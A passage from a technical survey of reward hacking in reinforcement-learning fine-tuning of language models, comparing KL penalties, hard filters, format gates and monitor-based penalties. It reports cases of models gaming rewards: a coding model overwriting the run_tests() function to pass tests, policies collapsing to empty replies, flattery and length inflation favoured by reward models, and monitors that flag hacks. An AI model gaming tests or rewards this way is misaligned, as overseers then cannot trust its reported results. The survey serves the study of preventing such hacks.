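A strict limit on repetition also rejects good text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that names and set phrases recur naturally in long documents. The phrase "the United States of America" is five words long, so an article that uses it four times would fail a limit of two repeats per 5-gram.

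Length rules can set a maximum, a minimum or a range. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a report on models that transcribe documents, caps responses at 6,144 tokens during reinforcement learning and penalizes any left unfinished at that limit. *Minerva* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning before the answer. *Human or Synthetic?* takes its range from the lengths of human-written examples. This range reduced the average generated response from 227 to 180 tokens on a helpfulness task and from 488 to 402 on summarization.

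Format filters use a parser to check that an output has the required parts. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning model, requires exactly one pair of tags around the model's reasoning, with the opening tag at the very start. A mathematical answer must then appear inside a box command, and an answer to a programming task must include at least one marked code block. A response that fails any condition gets a reward of 0 and is not graded further. One that passes gets 0.1, and the grader then checks its answer. The parser does not assess whether the reasoning makes sense.

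### A fluency threshold is not a KL penalty

A perplexity filter and a KL penalty both use the reference model's probabilities to discourage text that the reference would be unlikely to write. The difference between them becomes clear when the KL divergence is split into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[−log π_ref(y)] − E[−log π(y)].

A KL penalty applies to the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs, minus the policy's entropy. The average measures how improbable the outputs are under the reference, and the entropy measures how varied they are. A perplexity filter caps −log π_ref(y) for each output at a limit proportional to its length, but it doesn't constrain entropy. Because the KL penalty includes entropy, it also penalizes lost variety.

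Suppose a policy answers every prompt with the same 50-token string, which has a perplexity of 3 under the reference. By this measure the string is more fluent than most human writing, and it passes any reasonable perplexity threshold. Its probability under the reference is 3^−50, so −log π_ref(y) is about 55 nats. Because the policy's entropy is zero, the KL divergence is also about 55 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 5.5 points of reward. An unchanged reference policy might write 50-token texts with a perplexity of 12. Each text is much less probable, with −log π_ref(y) at about 124 nats, but the policy's entropy is equally large, so the KL divergence is zero.

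A KL penalty averages over outputs, so it can stay small even when a few outputs are extremely unlikely under the reference. If 1% of a policy's outputs are gibberish of a kind that has a total probability of e^−300 under the reference, and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence is only about 2.9 nats. A perplexity filter checks each output separately, so it would reject all of the gibberish.

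Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive", and one of their baselines collapsed onto a single fluent string. This baseline rewarded each output by its probability under the original model if it passed the classifier, and gave nothing if it failed. The trained policy produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples they drew. The sentence is fluent and positive, so a filter that checks each output separately for those two properties would not reject it.

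A second baseline, following Ziegler and colleagues, gave a reward of 1 for passing and subtracted a KL penalty. In 10,000 samples, it produced one sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. All passing outputs earn the same reward, so at the penalty's optimum they keep their relative probabilities from the original model, and neither sentence could dominate them unless it already did under that model. The training run may not have reached that optimum. The researchers' own method, which trains the policy toward π_F directly, kept far more variety, although on average some outputs still failed the constraint when training ended.

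Some rules limit collapse by comparing outputs with one another. *Human or Synthetic?* limits repeats within a document and also discards documents containing any 5-gram that appears in more than 5% of all generated documents. *KnowRL* discards a task whose wording overlaps too much with that of existing tasks. Whether an output passes these rules depends on the other outputs, so they are not hard filters in the sense used here, but they can catch a stock sentence that would pass if checked alone.

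### Why repetition needs its own filter

A fluency threshold can fail to reject repetitive text, because language models often give such text a very high probability even though people seldom write it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods, using a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, produced text with a perplexity of 1.50, and 74% of its passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human ones. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities gave a perplexity of 22.73 and almost no loops. A filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 20 would therefore accept a typical loop and reject much of the model's ordinary output.

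The cause is that repetition makes further repetition more probable. Xu and colleagues measured this with a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable on the second occurrence than on the first, even when the sentence was a random string of words. The probabilities kept rising until they levelled off, and they rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the model's human-written training text repeat the one before them.

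A rough calculation shows how a repetition loop lowers perplexity. Take a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 12 on first occurrence, which is a total negative log-likelihood of about 50 nats. If each token has a probability of 0.95 in every later copy, each copy adds about 1 nat. Ten occurrences, including the first, total about 59 nats over 200 tokens, a perplexity of 1.3. Ordinary text of the same length with a perplexity of 12 would total about 497 nats. An upper limit on perplexity that excluded the loop would also exclude the ordinary text. A lower limit could exclude only the loop in this comparison, but it would also reject legitimately predictable text, such as standard contract clauses.

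Newer models still behave this way. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models made smaller by pruning, repeats a sentence and finds that the model soon predicts its tokens with almost complete certainty. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. In a small artificial task from the same paper, including one looping example per thousand training sequences was enough to push the probability of continuing a loop toward one.

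Loops depend on temperature, which complicates training against them because a check can affect only outputs that the policy samples. In early runs for *Typhoon OCR 2*, responses rarely reached the length cap at a temperature of 1.0, and training did not reduce repetition under greedy decoding. The researchers lowered the temperature to 0.8 so that more of these failures would occur during training and receive the penalty.

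### A worked example

A policy with four possible responses is enough to show how filters and penalties combine. The ordinary response is harmless and mediocre, and the good one is better in both learned reward and true quality. The repetitive hack is looping text that the reward model overrates, and the fluent hack is a well-written but wrong answer that it overrates equally.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
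|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0998 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetitive hack | 0.0001 | 8 | −1 |
| Fluent hack | 0.0001 | 8 | −1 |

With a KL penalty at β = 1 and no filter, the tilt multiplies each probability by e^r, where r is the proxy reward. The ordinary response keeps its weight of 0.9, the good one rises to 0.271, and each hack rises to 0.298. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.767, gives each hack 16.9% of the output and the two hacks together 33.7%.

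Adding an n-gram filter that rejects the loop removes 0.298 from the total, leaving 1.469, so all the remaining shares grow by the same factor. The good response rises from 15.3% to 18.5%, but the fluent hack also rises, from 16.9% to 20.3%. Filtering before or after tilting gives the same result, since both operations multiply the probabilities. The table below gives the resulting shares in percent and the average true reward.

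| Constraint | Ordinary | Good | Repetitive hack | Fluent hack | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| β = 1, no filter | 50.9 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 16.9 | −0.18 |
| β = 1, n-gram filter | 61.3 | 18.5 | 0 | 20.3 | −0.02 |
| β = 2, no filter | 83.7 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| β = 2, n-gram filter | 84.1 | 15.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| No penalty, n-gram filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −1.00 |
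| No penalty, both hacks filtered | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Doubling β to 2 reduces the hacks to 1.0% of the output without a filter and to 0.5% with one. With the n-gram filter but no penalty, the fluent hack makes up all of the output. The filter adds only 0.0001 nats of divergence from the reference, since 99.99% of the reference's outputs pass. It blocks the loop completely but has no effect on the fluent hack, because a filter removes only the outputs it catches, while a penalty partly affects every output.

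A penalty strong enough to restrain an eight-point hack also restrains a one-point gain, so at β = 2 the policy gives the good response only about 15% of the time. Without a filter, the highest average true reward at any β is 0.144, and filtering out the loop raises that maximum only to 0.156. If the filter caught both hacks, the designers could drop the penalty and the policy would always give the good response, for an average true reward of 1.

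*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar loss in coding experiments. Without regularization, a policy exploited its grader in 49.8% of responses under the system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

The benefit of a partial filter also depends on whether β is fixed. The unfiltered policy at β = 1 has a KL divergence of about 2.28 nats from the reference. If the designers cap the divergence at that figure and then add the n-gram filter, the policy can move further toward the remaining high-reward responses, because none of the allowed divergence is used on the loop. The fluent hack then makes up about 31% of the output, almost as much as the two hacks combined did before the filter.

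## How reward hacks survive a KL penalty

As a defense against reward hacking, the KL penalty rests on a short argument:

1. The proxy reward is accurate for outputs like those of the reference policy.
2. A policy with a low KL divergence from the reference produces outputs like the reference's.
3. So the proxy reward stays accurate while the KL divergence stays low.

A policy can still hack its reward under a KL penalty, for three reasons. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it low and still occasionally produce an output that the reference model almost never would. The reference model is also only an imitation of human writing, and it gives some probability to behavior that no person would show. The learned reward can also be inaccurate on outputs that the reference model often produces, and staying close to the reference then offers little protection.

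### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can sometimes reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. A tail that shrinks like 1/t³ is heavy, while the normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

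If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Set the reference's average reward to zero, and let F(t) be the probability that one of its outputs scores above t. Choose a number c and a much larger threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t from F(t) to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Outputs in the boosted group score more than t each, so together they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

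(c/t) log(1/F(t)).

If the tail is heavy, then for any positive a, log(1/F(t)) is smaller than a·t when t is large enough. The divergence is then below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

For example, let F(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 10,000. The new policy produces an output scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand responses, which raises the average reward by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with F(t) = e^(−t), the gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

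The result also holds for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. One can multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the resulting distribution over responses.

None of this raises the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot move far without a substantial divergence, so it returns to the reference's level as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

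A larger β does not help either. The exponential tilt exists only if its normalizing constant Z is finite, and for a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite at every β. The penalized objective then has no upper bound.

Selecting outputs by a reward threshold fails under similar conditions. Kwa and colleagues considered a policy that samples from the reference and applies a hard filter, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted outputs falls back to the reference's average as the cutoff rises, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error is independent but has a sufficiently light tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward rises indefinitely with the cutoff.

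### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails in practice, using two open models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The chat model's texts are the more relevant sample because a reference policy writes text rather than random tokens.

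Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring strings. The best string scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, so a hack like this is no threat. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

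The theorem does not apply to a reward with an upper limit, so a judge that scores from 0 to 9 or a rule that gives 0 or 1 cannot produce this form of catastrophic Goodhart. Limiting the reward causes a different problem when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one and so would have no incentive to avoid the worse outcome.

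The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under a KL penalty. They are more worried about a KL budget. A policy on a fixed budget can make its hacks more extreme if it saves divergence by hacking less often or by giving up quality in its ordinary answers. Once hacks supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than hacking less often. This is an informal argument about a toy model, but it applies to the common practice of adjusting β to hit a target divergence.

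Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the ranking of responses does not change. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty at β = 1, using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A related penalty that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily mostly prevented the collapse.

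The same team also trained a policy to find token strings that fool an 8-billion-parameter reward model, this time without altering the scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from an outside reward model again rose and then fell. Although the theorem concerns the reference model's outputs and this tail appeared in the outputs of a policy trained to attack the reward model, the result is still a reason not to rely too much on measurements of ordinary text.

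Overoptimization can occur even when reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Yet Gao and colleagues saw their gold reward fall, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

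In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed. The proxy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, and zero for all other outputs. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. But an extremely high proxy score is far more likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error than from an excellent output.

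### A reference that only imitates people

A low divergence from the reference is reassuring only if the reference behaves acceptably. Designers usually trust the people whose writing the model learned from, but the reference is a statistical imitation of those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference leaves a loophole.

Training a model to imitate people minimizes the KL divergence of people from the model, the reverse of the direction the penalty uses. This training punishes the model heavily for giving a low probability to things people write, but only lightly for giving a small probability to things they never write. Suppose the reference matches people except that 1% of the time it takes an action they never take. The divergence of people from the reference is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent.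 A policy identical to the reference incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could have generated the human behavior it has seen, and gives each a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. For any such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts maximizing reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two programs.

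If switching to the reward-maximizing behavior takes Δ extra bits of code, the imitator must assign that behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A policy can therefore make the switch with a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This limit does not depend on how long the behavior lasts. More training data raises the limit only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

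No real language model is such an imitator, since the ideal version is impossible to compute. The narrower, practical claim is that when an imitator can't confidently predict what a person would do, it assigns some probability to simple behavior, and an optimizer can exploit that.

To test this, the researchers set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model with no chat training in this version, wrote the student's lines. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, with the same Mixtral model as its reference. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

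The researchers began with the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a setting that worked. When the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from starting to learn.

They therefore built a KL budget into the policy. At each token, the policy mixed its proposed distribution with Mixtral's in a proportion that kept it within the budget, then deducted the amount used. The budget covered the whole episode, and the researchers raised it gradually from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during training. They ran three policies at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward.

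The policies learned to output nothing, because an empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the policy did not always get an empty reply, but it used nearly all of the budget on the same strategy.

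Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. An empty turn is improbable at the start of a conversation, but after several of them Mixtral itself predicts another, so continuing adds very little divergence. Xu and colleagues found that repeating a sentence likewise makes further repetition more likely.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. It judged the base model better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. It also judged the base model more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policy in 96% of comparisons.

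A policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can follow a pattern in every conversation if the reference follows it in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was farther from human behavior than from the reference, though they did not measure the distance from human behavior.

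Retraining with 512-token transcripts and the same total budget halved the divergence available per token. The share of empty teacher turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and increased with a budget of 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to track total divergence, because a low average per token can simply mean that the policy diverged early in the transcript.

Cohen and colleagues' transcripts suggest that a rule rejecting empty teacher turns would have blocked this hack and almost nothing that a real teacher would write, but the team did not try one. The classifier's score for silence also made the hack unusually easy to find.

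Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than a limit on KL divergence, because it would raise the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect reference. They do not blame KL divergence itself, and propose changing the reference instead. The new reference would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it, and would ask for human help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build this reference efficiently for a language model.

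### Faults the reference already has

The case for the penalty also depends on the reward model being accurate near the reference model. Reward models lose accuracy far from their training data, but they can also be wrong about ordinary text. For example, human labelers may prefer flattery, and the reward model then learns that preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied answers that endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the share of such answers under the reference, and let Δ be their average lead in proxy reward over answers that correct the user. When the KL penalty is strong, the tilt increases their share by approximately

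p(1 − p)Δ/β.

If Δ is positive, even a very strong penalty leaves some increase. Raising β makes the increase smaller but does not reverse it. With a weaker penalty, the direction of the change can also depend on a few responses with very high rewards.

To estimate how often Δ is positive, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, its answers may differ from what a reference policy would write without that instruction.

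A second test applied best-of-n to ordinary samples. As n increased, flattery became more common on prompts where the reward models favored agreement and less common on the rest.

A large change of this kind requires little divergence. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time. Raising this to 60% takes only 0.19 nats. At β = 0.1, the tilt produces this increase if agreeing answers score just 0.125 points higher than corrections.

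Making answers longer also adds little divergence. Suppose the reference stops after each sentence with probability one in ten, so its answers average ten sentences. A policy that stops with probability one in twenty writes answers that average twenty sentences, and its divergence from the reference is only about 0.33 nats.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Most of the extra text was unnecessary. With a reward designed to discourage surplus length, the model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

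A KL penalty can limit length somewhat. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from ordinary PPO approached the model's maximum generation length, and PPO with a KL penalty gave shorter ones. This fits the calculation above, since the penalty is small for doubling the length once but large for growing to many times the usual length.

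*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats repetition and excess length as separate failures. It attributes repetition partly to a weak KL penalty and recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005. It attributes excess length to a training loss that averages over tokens in a way that favors long correct answers. Changing the KL coefficient does not correct that bias.

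Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to direct preference optimization, but the policies still overoptimized, and under small KL budgets they did worse than policies trained without the correction.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing one reward hack can encourage another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 in every run and, in some runs, also deducted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. In runs without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The KL penalty did not prevent the shift from long answers to overconfident ones.

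Faults also persist when the reward comes from a rule. The tilt preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, so a wrong answer that a checker accepts makes up the same share of rewarded outputs as it did under the reference.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this result as a baseline and show that actual training can depart from it in either direction. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the checker penalized the same error on the other 63 problems.

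When the same error was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average. One of the ten runs ended at 56% and raised that average considerably; the median was 11%. But with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. A hack that earns reward on many prompts can therefore spread much further than the tilt formula predicts.

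### The cost of a stronger penalty

A stronger penalty holds these faults back more, but it also restricts useful changes, because the divergence depends on how rare an output is under the reference, not on how good it is. In the flattery example, keeping agreement down to 35% would require raising β from 0.1 to about 0.55. Suppose the reference finds the correct solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and all its other attempts earn the same lower reward. For the correct solution to make up half the policy's output, its reward must be 0.92 points higher than the others' at β = 0.1, and about 5 points higher at β = 0.55. A strong penalty therefore holds back rare improvements the most, while still letting a common fault grow a little.

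*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that penalties on each token limit what the policy can learn, although they significantly reduce reward hacking. The tilt formula illustrates this limit. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1 but only about 22% at β = 0.3.

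## Rejecting, penalizing or discarding: where a filter acts during training

A filter defines which outputs fail a check, but developers must also choose how training handles those outputs. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces some failing outputs at almost every step. Developers can block the tokens that would lead to a failure, set a failing output's reward to zero, give it a fixed low reward, or drop it from the batch. They can also add a bonus to the reward of outputs that pass. The same check affects training differently in each case.

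### One group of four samples

A single GRPO update shows the differences. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, the responses sampled for the same prompt. The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the table below omits that step.

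Suppose that among four responses, a good answer receives a proxy reward of 1, two wrong answers receive 0, and a reward hack that the filter flags receives 5.

| Treatment of the flagged hack | Advantage of the good answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Bonus of 1 for every passing output | −0.25 | −1.25 | +2.75 |
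| Subtract 3 from its reward | +0.25 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Set its reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Set its reward to −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Drop it before taking the mean | +0.67 | −0.33 | no update |
| Drop it after taking the mean | −0.5 | −1.5 | no update |

Without a filter, the hack raises the mean reward so much that the update discourages even the good answer. A reward of 0 ranks the hack equal to an honest wrong answer, and a reward of −1 ranks it lower. The bonus of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for failing, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

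Dropping the hack before taking the mean is equivalent to giving it the average reward of the other three samples, 1/3, because the mean is 1/3 either way and the other samples' advantages are the same. Dropping is therefore more lenient than a reward of zero whenever the other samples' average reward is positive, and it becomes more lenient as the policy improves. It removes the incentive to hack without adding a disincentive. If the hack is dropped only after it has raised the mean, the update still discourages the good answer.

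Token blocking acts before the reward is computed. The sampler gives forbidden tokens zero probability during generation, so another response enters the group in place of the hack. This works only for rules that an unfinished output can already break, such as a banned word or a misplaced tag. It also distorts the distribution, as Kim and colleagues' "malaria" example illustrates. Because the policy never produces the hack during training, the hack never gets a negative advantage and can return if developers later remove the block.

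### How large a penalty has to be

Subtracting a fixed amount works like a hard filter only if the amount is larger than any reward lead a hack can have over a passing output. In the example, subtracting 5 gives the hack the same reward as a wrong answer, but a hack that scores 8 would still end up 3 points above the wrong answer. A learned reward model has no known maximum score, so no fixed subtraction is certain to be enough. Replacing the reward with a fixed value is safer because the hack's original score then has no effect.

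The fixed value also has to be low enough. If the hack keeps its reward of 5, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies the hack's odds against a wrong answer by e⁵, or about 148. Subtracting 3 from the reward reduces that factor to about 7.4. Setting the reward to 0 only returns the hack to its original odds, and setting it to −1 multiplies those odds by 0.37. At β = 0.1, a reward of −1 divides the odds by about 22,000, which is close to exclusion, but only an infinitely large penalty gives the filtered distribution exactly.

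A very large penalty causes a different problem. If the hack's reward is −100, the group mean drops to −24.75. The good answer then has an advantage of +25.75 and each wrong answer +24.75, so the update reinforces both almost equally. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages to about 0.59 and 0.57, which are still nearly equal.

### Gates and format bonuses

A format check can enter the reward as a gate or as a bonus. If r(y) is the reward for the answer and b(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a gate pays b(y) · r(y), while a bonus of size w pays r(y) + w · b(y). A wrong answer in perfect format earns nothing under the gate and w under the bonus. *Magistral* combines the two. A response that fails its format check earns nothing, and one that passes earns 0.1 before grading. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used the purely additive form in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety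 Alignment for Large Language Models*, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the sum of a task reward and a format reward.

A format bonus is most harmful on hard problems, for reasons that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked out. They considered a reward of α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format and γ for anything else (this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). A correct answer must also have the right format. The expected update to the model's reasoning then splits into two pulls:

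- toward reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β) × P(correct);
- toward reasoning that leads to the right format, with weight (β − γ) × P(format).

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, and the policy gets the format right 90% of the time. On a problem it solves half the time, the weights are 0.45 for correctness and 0.09 for format. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, they are 0.009 and 0.09, so format has ten times the weight of correctness, although the format bonus is only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

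The incentive from the format bonus disappears once every line of reasoning ends in the right format, because no more of the bonus can be earned. It persists when format depends on the reasoning. For example, if long reasoning runs out of space before the final answer, the bonus favors short reasoning even when it is wrong.

Giving wrong answers a negative score does not fix this. Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences α − β and β − γ affect the update, so rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1 still give half a point for format. Setting β equal to γ removes the separate reward for format and turns the bonus into a gate. They also derive a correction that keeps the bonus but divides each part of the reward by its current success rate. In the example, the weights would then stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however hard the problem was. But the success rate has to be estimated from sampled responses,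 so the correction is undefined when none of them is correct.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the entire reward for open-ended safety prompts came from a surface check. Any response with a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry" earned the maximum. Ordinary GRPO quickly reached near-perfect training rewards, but evaluation with a stricter judge showed that the policy had not learned to respond safely.

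*Right in the Right Way* (2026) directly compares adding two reward terms with multiplying them. One term comes from a program that checks the answer, and the other from a discriminator, a second model that can detect hacked solutions. On a coding task with an easy hack, hacked solutions still received a reward under the sum, while the product fell to zero once the discriminator detected them. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference because the additive reward also led to small, targeted fixes.

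Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also reports that when a model can't yet solve its problems, an added format reward can climb to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Verma recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct. The evidence comes from one author's small-scale runs on one or a few GPUs.

Verma ran into a more complicated case when training a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. The reward started with F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It added points for words that appeared in the retrieved passages and subtracted points for excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.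 Training collapsed around step 1,302 and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length.

The version that worked multiplied the behavioral terms by a factor that depended on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · A,

where A is the sum of the behavioral terms and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma chose a smooth factor over a yes-or-no gate so that nearly correct answers would still get some credit. With it, the agent stopped hacking. The ungated sum did worse, and a run on F1 alone collapsed into excessive tool calls. One weakness of the formula is that A also contains the penalties, so a completely wrong answer escapes the charge for excessive searching.

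### Penalizing or discarding flagged code

Aria Wong compared penalizing with discarding in a coding benchmark released in December 2025. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) followed up with longer training and ten runs per setting. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for meeting a basic requirement on the code.

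The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every 2025 run, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of test responses and, in another 14%, solved the problem but still overwrote the function.

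Wong either penalized or discarded samples that a monitor flagged as hacks. The penalty subtracted 3 points, the full reward for passing the tests. Discarding, which Wong calls screening, removed the samples from the update. The monitors included perfect labels, labels flipped at random until 90% or 70% were right, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a language model as judge. Wong ran each setting three times.

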